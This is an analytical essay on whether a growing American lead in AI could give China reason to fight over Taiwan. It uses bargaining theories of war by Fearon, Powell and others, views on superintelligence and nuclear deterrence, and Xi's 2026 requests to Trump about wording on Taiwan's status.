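An advantage to striking first would add to the danger. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The more a surprise attack improves the odds of winning, the fewer bargains there are that both sides would prefer to attacking first. According to Yoder, experts widely believe that a successful invasion of Taiwan would have to begin with disabling strikes on American forces in the Pacific. He adds that American interceptors stopped more than 99% of incoming missiles in the Iran war, which should make such strikes look less promising.

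Once the American lead has stopped growing, China has little reason to fight. In the example, its chance of winning is now 0.3 and a war is worth only 0.1 to it, so even a poor settlement is better. American promises should also be easier to believe, because the terms already reflect American strength and Washington will not gain more power that would let it demand more.

Beijing could still refuse a deal and hold out for better terms. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides international cooperation into a bargaining problem, in which governments choose a deal, and an enforcement problem, in which they keep to it. Political scientists had generally thought that governments cooperate more easily when they care more about the future, because they don't want to lose the benefits of a deal by cheating. Fearon pointed out that caring about the future also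 makes them bargain harder, because better terms are worth waiting for if a deal will last for decades. A settlement on Taiwan would have to last for decades, so Beijing might stall for years while it built up its own forces and AI.

Stalling makes the most sense if Beijing expects to catch up. China would then be the rising state, and Washington would have to ask whether Beijing would still respect the status quo once its chance of winning had returned to 0.5. Some Americans might argue for using the US lead before it disappeared.

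Keeping up would also be expensive, and Powell describes how that kind of expense can lead to war even without a shift in power. A state that must keep arming indefinitely to deter an attack may decide that one attempt to remove the threat would cost less. If China stalled for years while spending heavily to stay close to American AI, it could reach the same conclusion.

If the lead is still growing, the original problem can return. Suppose China's chance of winning has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 and will soon fall to 0.1. If war costs 0.2, fighting now is worth 0.1 to Beijing. That is no more than Washington could concede now, so Beijing gains nothing by fighting. If war cost only 0.1, fighting would be worth 0.2, and Beijing would again be tempted to fight. A weaker China has less to gain from war but also less reason to trust an American promise, because it can do less if Washington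 breaks it.

This adds to the objection that Aschenbrenner's offer would come too late. If superintelligence kept widening the American lead, as he expects, Beijing would have little reason to believe that the United States would keep to its first terms.

### Bargaining over a source of power

Control of Taiwan, with its chip factories, would change what each state could do later. A hostile power that held the island could also obstruct China's access to the open ocean. The example so far has left out these effects by treating Taiwan as a prize that two states can divide again each year without becoming stronger or weaker.

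In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studied disputes in which each concession makes the other side stronger and so leads to further demands. He found that these disputes usually should not end in war. If each concession changes the military odds only slightly, the weaker side does better to keep giving up small pieces than to fight, and the stronger side does better to keep its demands small. War can break out when a single concession would cause a jump in the odds. He gives the example of two states separated by a river. A state that lets its rival across may soon be unable to defend its capital, so it may fight over a strip of land that is worth little in itself.

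Finland's leaders reasoned this way in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

In Fearon's model, a jump in power of any size can cause a war if both states care enough about the future. Powell showed that this depends on how the model counts the losses from fighting. If war destroys a fixed share of the benefits, only a large jump is certain to cause war. When that share is a fifth, the concession has to improve the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

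Taking over Taiwan might well improve China's position by that much, while a modest limit on American arms sales probably would not. Washington and Beijing could therefore bargain over arms sales in small steps, each watching what the other did next, but they could not hand over the island that way. A transfer would be unusually believable, though, because Washington could not easily take back an island that Chinese troops had occupied. In the worked example, by contrast, Washington concedes everything in the present period and takes it back later. No advocate of a US lead proposes giving up Taiwan, and the concessions that can be derived from their plans, such as limits on arms sales or access to American models, are ones Washington could withdraw.

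Washington could also bargain over the AI lead itself. In *Bargaining over power* (2011), the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux asks why a rising state does not give up some of its future strength. In his model, two states that can trade military resources as well as territory never fight, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. One precedent for such a trade is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the United States agreed to while it was building the world's most powerful battle fleet. The treaty limited the navies of five powers and led to the scrapping of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

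AI would be harder to trade away than battleships. Chadefaux finds that war becomes possible again when the same resource provides both wealth and military power, because a state may lose too much by giving it up. A battleship does little for the economy, but people would also expect the AI that might change the military balance to produce new medicines and economic growth. A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against others, and Washington would have to consider Russia. Even a government willing to limit its AI might find the domestic politics too difficult. In 1930 a gunman shot Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that many right-wing politicians regarded as treason.

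Chadefaux also finds that war is more likely if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising state will then not give up enough today to make up for the other's losses tomorrow. He suggests that autocracies are probably more patient than democracies, so the worst combination would be a rising democracy and a declining autocracy. A United States with an AI lead and a China without one would fit this description. But he warns that nobody can directly observe how much a government values the future, which makes the idea very hard to test.

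### When the shift is a choice

In the worked example, both governments know that power is about to shift and neither can stop it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts come instead from military investments that a government chooses to make. If a rival can see such an investment, it can threaten to attack before the investment increases the government's power, and a government that believes the threat will not invest. Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when investments are fully visible. Preventive war requires uncertainty as well as a potential shift in power. If a government might arm in secret and reveal its new power only after acquiring it, its rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the government is arming.

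The paper's main case is the Iraq War of 2003, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. Saddam Hussein had no nuclear weapons programme, but the American government believed he did. The article says the theory offers some reassurance that the United States won't attack China to stop its rise, because acquiring nuclear weapons is one of the easiest ways to shift power quickly, and China has had them since 1964.

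The finding is less reassuring if AI offers another way to shift power quickly. It also raises two problems for advocates of a US lead. If Beijing could see an American military AI programme clearly, and could credibly threaten to attack it, Washington might have to stop short of the lead that the strategy depends on. If the programme were secret, Beijing might attack on suspicion. Such suspicion seems likely, because it would be much harder for Beijing to judge what a data centre was being used for than to count ships in a dockyard.

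It is also unclear how far an American lead would be a choice in Debs and Monteiro's sense. Private companies develop most of the systems involved, largely to sell products, and those systems may turn out to have military uses. Beijing can threaten Washington over a weapons programme, but it would struggle to deter an entire industry, and Washington might not be able to stop that industry on demand. The more the lead comes from ordinary commerce, the more it resembles economic growth and the more strongly Fearon's original problem applies.

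### What the model leaves out

Fearon's model assumes that each government knows what the other wants. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, instead models a declining state that is unsure of a rising state's goals. The declining state can hedge by containing the rising one to a limited extent without going to war. Hedging makes it less worthwhile for a hostile rising state to pretend to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly intentions. In the article's model, that evidence is enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large, and preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals conflict.

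Taiwan fits neither assumption neatly. Beijing knows that Washington opposes unification by force, but it is less sure whether Washington would tolerate peaceful unification, or whether some Americans want Taiwan to remain separate for good. If Beijing is really unsure, it could learn something about American goals from US restraint during the AI race, and it would have reason to keep building its own AI while it watched. If it has already decided that those goals are hostile, it will learn little from restraint.

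The model also treats each country as a single actor with one set of interests. Fearon accepts that this leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer its harms. Powell shows how war can result when winning would make a faction more likely to stay in power. Its leaders may prefer a large share of what is left after the fighting to a small share of a peaceful settlement. In China, this may currently favour peace. Yoder thinks the Communist Party's hold on power is secure, so it has little to gain at home from an invasion and a great deal to lose if one fails. An American lead that seemed to threaten the party could change that judgement. In the United States, presidents change, so a different president would have to keep the promise twenty years later.

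The example's largest omission is Taiwan's own role, since it treats the island only as a prize. Lin describes a second commitment problem, between Taipei and Beijing. Taipei fears that any concession on "one China" would strengthen Beijing's claim and let it press for unification with less international protest. Beijing fears that Taiwan would use any additional international space to move towards formal independence. Relations improved under President Ma Ying-jeou, from 2008 to 2016, because the two sides agreed that there was one China and left its meaning open. Even then, Beijing allowed Taiwan little more international space, and Lin thinks this eventually led the rapprochement to collapse.

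An American lead could make this second problem worse. In a 2019 survey that Lin cites, 62% of respondents in Taiwan said they would support independence if declaring it would not provoke a Chinese invasion. Fear of invasion now holds many of them back. If American AI made an invasion hopeless, more Taiwanese voters might want to give up the status quo just as Washington was asking Beijing to trust that it would last.

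## Would an AI lead shift power enough for the problem to arise?

A small shift in power would give Beijing no reason to fight early. In the worked example, Beijing could tolerate a fall in its chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.42, but a fall to 0.3 led to war. Whether an American lead in AI could shift power that much depends on how long the lead is and what it would be worth against a country with nuclear weapons.

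### How far ahead is the United States?

In late 2026 the United States leads China in AI by months rather than years. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many AI tests into one index, finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

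In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, and some commentators thought America's lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in one popular ranking it beat the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, at 40% lower cost. A week later British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser to exploit. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. These were preliminary tests of one skill, but hacking matters more to the military balance than how well a chatbot answers the public.

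China had been catching up in hacking too. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the British institute found that two earlier Chinese open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap for open models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the overall performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record.

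American companies and officials may now be widening the gap again. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources who say OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers by blocking distillation, the training of a model on the answers of a more capable one. China's Z.AI has missed its planned November release of a flagship model. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months, which is well within the range of the past three years.

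The data centre rule took effect the day Trump made his remark to Xi about Taiwan independence, so Beijing received both a reassurance about the island and a new restriction on its AI.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capability into what it develops with its own chips, researchers and data, and what it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. The more China relies on American inputs, the more Washington can choose how large the gap will be. That makes the lead more like the deliberate military investments that Debs and Monteiro studied, which a rival may try to deter.

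Armed forces take years to design, buy and learn to use new weapons, so a seven-month lead in released models would not decide a war by itself. American laboratories may have better unreleased systems, but a large shift in power would still require AI to turn a lead of months into a much bigger military advantage.

### The case for a large shift

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that superintelligence could speed up all later military innovation. They think a country that alone possessed it might therefore overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

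They distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue its adversaries, though they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. It might come from new kinds of drones, or from a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, for example if the country could locate every missile submarine or stop every incoming missile.

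Dominance below the nuclear level would be enough to change a war over Taiwan. If American drones could sink an invasion fleet, or American hackers could shut down the ports it sailed from, China would keep its nuclear missiles but could not land an army on the island.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that pursuing such an advantage could tempt rivals to act while they still can. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of similar action already deters a bid for dominance through AI, because a rival could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If they are right, Beijing could try to slow American AI development directly instead of fighting over Taiwan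 or accepting decline.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more worried about speed. AI that helps to build better AI could set off an "intelligence explosion" and give one state a decisive advantage very quickly. In a 2023 survey they cite of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Powell's condition for war depends on how much power shifts within a single period, so even a moderate advantage could be dangerous if it arrived that fast.

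AI capability is also harder to measure than numbers of planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could disagree about which of them AI favoured and go to war, each expecting to win. One might not know that the other had broken into its networks. Both of Fearon's causes of war could then apply, since Beijing would doubt American promises as well as American estimates of who would win.

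### Fearon's reply

Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would prevent most of this shift. In his essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of the American population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AI would not enable the United States to conquer China.

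To escape this condition, the United States would need either to destroy China's nuclear forces before they could fire or to stop almost every warhead. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success, because the necessary information would not exist.

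China could also make a disarming strike harder by multiplying decoys, cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks and sending orders using printed tables of random codes. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, China could keep missile submarines in Qinghai Lake. Missile defence is difficult too, because hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably and a country could smuggle bombs in instead of delivering them by missile.

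Fearon argues that so long as China can retaliate, a serious conflict between the United States and China is more like an auction than a wrestling match, which the stronger wrestler can win even if he cares less about the prize. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. How much each side cares about the outcome therefore matters at least as much as its conventional strength.

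Fearon allows some exceptions. He has no answer for an AI that could control the minds of generals or leaders, though he thinks the nuclear balance would then be among the lesser problems. AI might also make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed. He expects China to respond by strengthening its forces, which would be expensive and possibly dangerous, and he thinks a planned attack would remain unlikely. The greater danger would come in a crisis, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike.

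Rendall and colleagues object that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable. People speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but Fearon also names limits that greater intelligence would not remove, such as missing information and the time it takes to build things. His argument does require China to keep its forces hidden and dispersed, which it has strong reason to do.

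### Does the argument apply to Taiwan?

Fearon mainly argues that no country can safely invade a nuclear-armed state. To settle Taiwan's future, however, the United States would only need to stop Chinese troops from taking the island, not invade China. China's nuclear forces can protect Shanghai, but its troops would still have to cross more than 100 kilometres of open water to reach Taiwan.

Fearon accepts that AI could matter a great deal in conventional wars. He compares it to the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine slow Russian advances. He warns that if China were first to acquire much better targeting, it could disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An American lead should instead make such an attack harder. Fearon guesses that AI will generally favour the defender, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance, and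 an invasion fleet would be very exposed.

A technology that helps defenders usually makes war less likely, because it gives nobody a better chance of conquest. Taiwan is different because Beijing wants territory it does not control. A better defence would preserve the island's self-government and could make a declaration of independence much safer. The United States could therefore create a commitment problem over Taiwan without gaining any ability to conquer Chinese territory.

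Each side's willingness to risk nuclear war would still matter once fighting began. Fearon lists Taiwan with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir as disputes in which states may care enough to take that risk. Xi calls Taiwan the most important issue in US-China relations, while Washington has had no treaty obligation to defend it since its alliance with Taipei ended, so Beijing might expect the Americans to back down first. But conventional forces would influence which side had to make the first nuclear threat. If American AI had helped to sink the invasion fleet, Beijing would have to threaten nuclear war to reverse its defeat, against an opponent that could retaliate. If Chinese troops had already taken Taipei, Washington would have to decide whether to make such a threat.

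How quickly an AI lead could shift military power also depends on the kind of weapon. Fearon stresses that even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. A lead of a few months could easily disappear before the drones reached the Pacific. Cyberweapons need much less of this. Fearon concedes that if one side could disable the other's command and targeting systems while protecting its own, that side's conventional forces could become far more effective for a time, though he does not know whether this is realistic. The large American advantage in the July hacking tests is therefore more relevant to Taiwan than the average gap between models.

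### Would Beijing strike first?

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, rejects the idea that building AGI would automatically bring dominance. A government would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence at an acceptable cost, and would sometimes fail. Yet the study concludes that the race could increase the risk of military conflict. It treats the period when one country is close to AGI as a separate phase with its own choices, but warns that nobody may be able to tell when that phase has begun.

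CNAS also recommends that the US government run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Chinese planners could run the same exercise with the roles reversed.

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined preventive attack in a 2025 working paper. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their view that neither country would readily go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. Training an AI model looks much like ordinary business. Burdette and three colleagues judge it unlikely overall that AI will cause the next major war in another 2025 article, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

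One of those colleagues, Karl Mueller, explains part of the reasoning in his chapter of the RAND collection. AI would have to give leaders a motive for war, and deterrence would also have to fail. China might never have that motive, because it could let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

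Rendall and colleagues see more danger. They think leaders may now dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely, but that clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change their minds. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and either government might take a similar risk to avoid permanent inferiority.

However, a preventive attack need not begin with Taiwan. Mueller includes sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination among the possible methods, and some of these take so few resources that a state might try them even with little chance of success. An invasion of Taiwan would take far more and would leave the data centres in America running. It would make sense as a response to an AI lead mainly if Beijing thought it was about to lose the island, or wanted to cut off the Taiwanese chips those data centres depend on.

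### What does Beijing believe?

Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AI than on what it can do. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons but Xi disagrees, China could still attack. There is little direct evidence of what Xi thinks about a decisive lead. The Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI called it a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Both documents treat AI as important to national power, which is a much weaker claim than that the first country to build AGI could dictate terms to the others.

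China's behaviour suggests that its leaders do not yet hold that belief. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If officials believe China Daily's report that the gap is shrinking, they expect no large shift against them, though a state newspaper has a reason to report good news.

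Those expectations could change, and China's past behaviour gives some idea of what might follow. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008), by M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that China had used force in only six of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. It also found that China was most likely to fight when its bargaining position in a dispute was getting worse. This was particularly true against strong opponents or where China held little or none of the land it claimed, and both conditions apply to Taiwan.

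In September 1954 China shelled islands held by Taipei while the United States was moving towards a defence treaty with Taipei. In 1995 and 1996 it fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan after Washington had allowed President Lee Teng-hui to visit the United States. Fravel explains both crises by Beijing's fear that it was losing Taiwan for good. This is the best historical evidence that the commitment problem affects Chinese decisions. But Beijing used limited force each time and did not try to invade, and the 1954 attack failed to prevent the treaty. Both times, a change in Taiwan's own position alarmed Beijing. American technology had been far ahead of China's for decades without causing a war over the island.

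### Which figures in the example would change?

The views differ over separate parts of the worked example, so several of them could be right at once.

| View | What it changes in the example | Beijing's reason to fight early |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic monopoly (Hendrycks and colleagues) | China's later chance of winning falls towards zero, and it loses its nuclear deterrent | Much stronger |
| Subnuclear dominance (Hendrycks and colleagues) | China's later chance of taking Taiwan falls, but its nuclear deterrent survives | Stronger, unless it already expects war to be ruinous |
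| Intelligence explosion (Rendall and colleagues) | The shift comes sooner, so the present period counts for less | Stronger |
| Surviving second strike (Fearon) | Losses from war stay very high, and China keeps some bargaining power whatever happens to its conventional forces | Weaker |
| Difficulty of turning AGI into power (CNAS) | The shift is smaller or comes later | Weaker |
| Leaders' expectations (Mueller) | Beijing's own estimates replace the true figures | Stronger or weaker |
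| Past uses of force (Fravel) | Waiting looks worse when Taiwan seems to be slipping away | Stronger at those times |

The risk would be greatest if Beijing expected American AI to make an invasion hopeless within a year or two and also expected Taiwan to use that protection to become formally independent. Washington may have little control over how fast AI improves, but it can influence what Beijing expects to happen to Taiwan.

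## What would a guarantee of the status quo contain, and would Beijing want it?

Washington could try to shape Beijing's expectations by guaranteeing the status quo. The United States would promise not to make Taiwan independent, and in exchange China would promise not to use force. These terms are a reconstruction from Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference.

Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on what they were guaranteeing. Charles Glaser's *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015) points out that they disagree about what the status quo is. Beijing counts Taiwan as part of its homeland, so it sees control of the island as a matter of its own security, while Washington sees it as expansion. A useful guarantee would therefore have to spell out what each government would say and do.

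### From a form of words to a treaty

The weakest guarantee would repeat that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence. President Bill Clinton said this in Shanghai in 1998, and nothing would change in practice if another president said it. The phrase is also easy to drop. The State Department removed it from its online fact sheet on Taiwan in May 2022, restored it a few weeks later and removed it again in February 2025. Beijing protested both removals, so it evidently attaches some value to the words.

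Saying that the United States "opposes" independence would go further. Jennifer Welch, who handled China and Taiwan on the National Security Council under Trump and Joe Biden, thinks the verb implies "an active effort to contain" forces Beijing regards as pro-independence. She also thinks China would use the change to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support (Gan and Jiang, 2026, *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*).

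The main problem with this wording is Beijing's definition of independence. Beijing treats President Lai's claim that Taiwan is already sovereign as separatism, so an American government that accepted the definition would be opposing Taiwan's elected president. Beijing could then ask Washington to refuse him a stopover in the United States, or to stop backing Taiwan's participation in international organisations. Washington could reduce this risk by saying it opposed only a formal declaration of independence. It could also oppose changes to the status quo by either side, as President George W. Bush did beside China's premier in December 2003. His statement criticised Taiwan's leader, but it also applied to a Chinese invasion.

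Endorsing peaceful unification would be a larger step, because it would end Washington's neutrality on the final outcome. Taiwan's voters would learn that their main protector wanted them to join China. According to China's official account, Xi asked the United States to "support China's peaceful reunification" when he met Biden in November 2023. In a milder version, Washington would say only that it would accept unification if Taiwan's people freely agreed to it.

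A fourth communiqué could put any of these sentences into a document issued by both governments. Presidents can agree to one without Congress, as Nixon and Carter did, and Beijing would quote it for decades. But a communiqué can leave a disagreement unresolved, as the 1972 one did. Beijing's public position is that Washington should keep to the three existing communiqués, as China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the May summit.

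A treaty would be the strongest form of guarantee because it would bind both states in international law, but two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it. It would also be awkward for Beijing to sign a treaty with a foreign power about how to treat Taiwan, which it calls a domestic matter. Beijing's public requests in 2026 were about wording.

### What Xi asked for in 2026

Xi raised Taiwan at each of his three meetings with Trump that year. In Beijing on 14 May, he told Trump that "Taiwan independence" and peace in the Taiwan Strait were "as irreconcilable as fire and water", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also warned of "clashes and even conflicts" if Washington mishandled the issue. The account includes no reply from Trump on Taiwan.

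The Washington Examiner's *Xi warns Trump of 'clashes' and 'conflicts' over Taiwan* cites an anonymous White House official, quoted in the Washington Post, who said Trump moved on to the next subject. Chronicle.lu's *Trump leaves Beijing with few wins but warm words for Xi* reports that Trump told reporters on the way home that he had heard Xi out on independence and "made no commitment either way". Yet he told Fox News that the two men had talked about Taiwan "the whole night". Both accounts could be true if Trump said little in the formal talks and more that evening.

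In the same interview, according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026), Trump insisted that US policy had not changed, but said he was "not looking to have somebody go independent" and did not want to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war. He thought China would be "OK" if things stayed as they were. He also said he had discussed AI with Xi the previous night and that the United States was leading "by a lot". So Xi has already heard an American president talk about an AI lead and Taiwan on the same evening, although Trump described no deal connecting them.

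Beijing and Washington then described the summit differently. Wang Yi said the Chinese side felt that the United States "does not stand for or accept" Taiwan's moving towards independence, a stronger position than any Washington had formally stated. The US Secretary of State denied any change of policy, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. The German broadcaster DW reported that Taiwan's foreign ministry replied to Trump that the island was already "a sovereign and independent democratic nation".

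At the White House on 24 September, Xi asked for the stronger verb, saying he hoped the United States would "adhere to the correct position of opposing 'Taiwan independence'", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). The word "adhere" implied that Washington already held this position. Gan and Jiang call this Xi's first public request that Trump change the American stance. China had asked the Trump administration privately in 2025, and Xi had asked Biden in November 2024.

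Xinhua reported what Trump said in September about trade and AI but did not report any reply from him on Taiwan. The American summary did not mention Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). Taiwan's deputy foreign minister concluded that US policy had not changed, despite Beijing's efforts (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026).

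Xi asked for less when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least in the official account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and the word "oppose" does not appear in its account of his remarks. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) translates the phrase as "keep doing the right thing", which would suggest that Xi was fairly satisfied with American conduct. Trump was still holding back a large arms package for Taiwan at the time. He replied that the United States "does not support" independence, which is the old wording.

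The two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution told Gan and Jiang in September that Xi was trying to link this slogan to opposing Taiwan's independence. Beijing could therefore use the action plan to ask Washington again for the stronger verb, "oppose".

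The dispute over one verb makes more sense if Beijing doubts American promises. Most of what Washington could offer would benefit Beijing only if later presidents kept to it. But if a president said "oppose", Taiwan's confidence in the United States might suffer the same day, and a later president could not fully repair the damage by going back to the old phrase. Taiwan has a good deal of confidence to lose, since about half of its public has expected the United States to send soldiers if China invades, in polls over the past five years reported by ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026).

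### Three designs for a long truce

Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had advised President Clinton, proposed that Taipei and Beijing negotiate, with American help, an "agreed framework" lasting 20 to 30 years. Taipei would put off formal independence and Beijing would stop threatening to attack, which would remove what each side feared most. His article, Brookings' *Preventing a War Over Taiwan* (2005), argues that Beijing had made war more likely by never saying exactly what would count as declaring independence. Taiwan's leaders had called the island an independent, sovereign country for more than a decade without dramatic consequences, and might have come to think Beijing's threat was a bluff.

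Turton (2005), a blogger who writes about Taiwan, asked how a generation of peace would differ from independence "in all but name". When the truce ended, people who had grown up under it would have even less reason to accept rule from Beijing.

A 20-year truce signed in 2005 would have expired in 2025. China's armed forces grew much stronger over those two decades, so Beijing would have negotiated again from a better position. Under a growing American AI lead, it would have to expect a worse one. The same truce would then be worth less to Beijing, unless it expected to catch up before the truce ended.

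Charles Glaser's bargain would give Beijing much more than the status quo. The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would settle its maritime and land disputes in the South and East China Seas peacefully and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia. Glaser expected the bargain to remove the most likely cause of a war between the two countries and one of the main reasons China distrusts the United States. China's concessions would also be evidence that its aims were limited. He thought the decision was close and admitted that the bargain would put the freedoms of Taiwan's people at risk.

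Charles Glaser quotes two critics of the concession, Nancy Tucker and Bonnie Glaser, who predicted that China would conclude that a weaker United States "could be pressured and manipulated". An AI lead would weaken this objection, because a concession from a dominant country would be hard to mistake for a retreat. But Charles Glaser's main reason for conceding was that war is more likely when a country's share of the benefits lags behind its power, and he was writing about a rising China. If American power were growing instead, his argument would give Washington less reason to concede anything.

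Charles Glaser also warns that if Washington only hinted that it might one day stop defending Taiwan, Taipei could be tempted to declare independence while it still expected help, just as Beijing was starting to doubt that help would come. The same could happen during long negotiations over a guarantee.

In *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (2023), the American China specialists Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argue that threats deter only when combined with assurances. If Beijing believes it will lose Taiwan whether or not it attacks, a threat to defend the island gives it no reason to hold back. They would strengthen Taiwan's defences while making clear that Washington and Taipei were not using that strength to seek permanent separation. Washington would accept any outcome that the two sides reached peacefully and with the consent of Taiwan's people.

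Defense Priorities, a Washington group that favours a more restrained foreign policy, similarly argues that the status quo has lasted because the United States armed Taiwan, accepted Beijing's goal of peaceful unification and discouraged moves towards independence.

The main objection is that Beijing can accept an assurance and keep pressuring Taiwan anyway. China has increased its military and other pressure on the island in recent years, even as Trump has spoken more warmly of Xi. But Trump's record is a poor test of whether assurances work, because he also weakened the threat of American intervention when he asked why Americans should cross an ocean to fight.

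Of the three designs, this one fits an American AI lead best because it lets the United States grow stronger. The United States would have to explain what the strength is for, and Beijing would have to believe the explanation.

### Would Beijing see a truce or a permanent separation?

Beijing wants unification, and a guarantee of the status quo would not bring that any closer. If the United States were permanently dominant, Beijing might never get another chance to change Taiwan's status. Xi has said that China cannot pass the Taiwan problem down from generation to generation, and a 30-year truce would do roughly that.

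Many people in China already suspect that Washington wants Taiwan to stay separate from China. Charles Glaser quotes the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi, who wrote in 2012 that American arms sales fed a suspicion that Washington would disregard Chinese interests "as long as China's power position is secondary to America's". To accept a guarantee from a United States with a large AI lead, Beijing would have to trust Washington while China was in that weaker position.

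However, Beijing would compare the guarantee with its alternatives, which might be a war it expected to lose or a stronger Taiwan that felt safe enough to declare independence. A guarantee could be better than either if it ruled out independence and left unification possible. Beijing has also said it can wait a long time for a final settlement, as Lieberthal noted.

The earlier worked example illustrates how much depends on keeping unification possible. Fighting now was worth 0.3 to Beijing, and fighting after the shift in power was worth 0.1. Suppose unification is worth 1 and living with the status quo forever is worth 0.25. A guarantee that removed all hope of unification would then be worse for Beijing than fighting now, even if Beijing trusted Washington completely.

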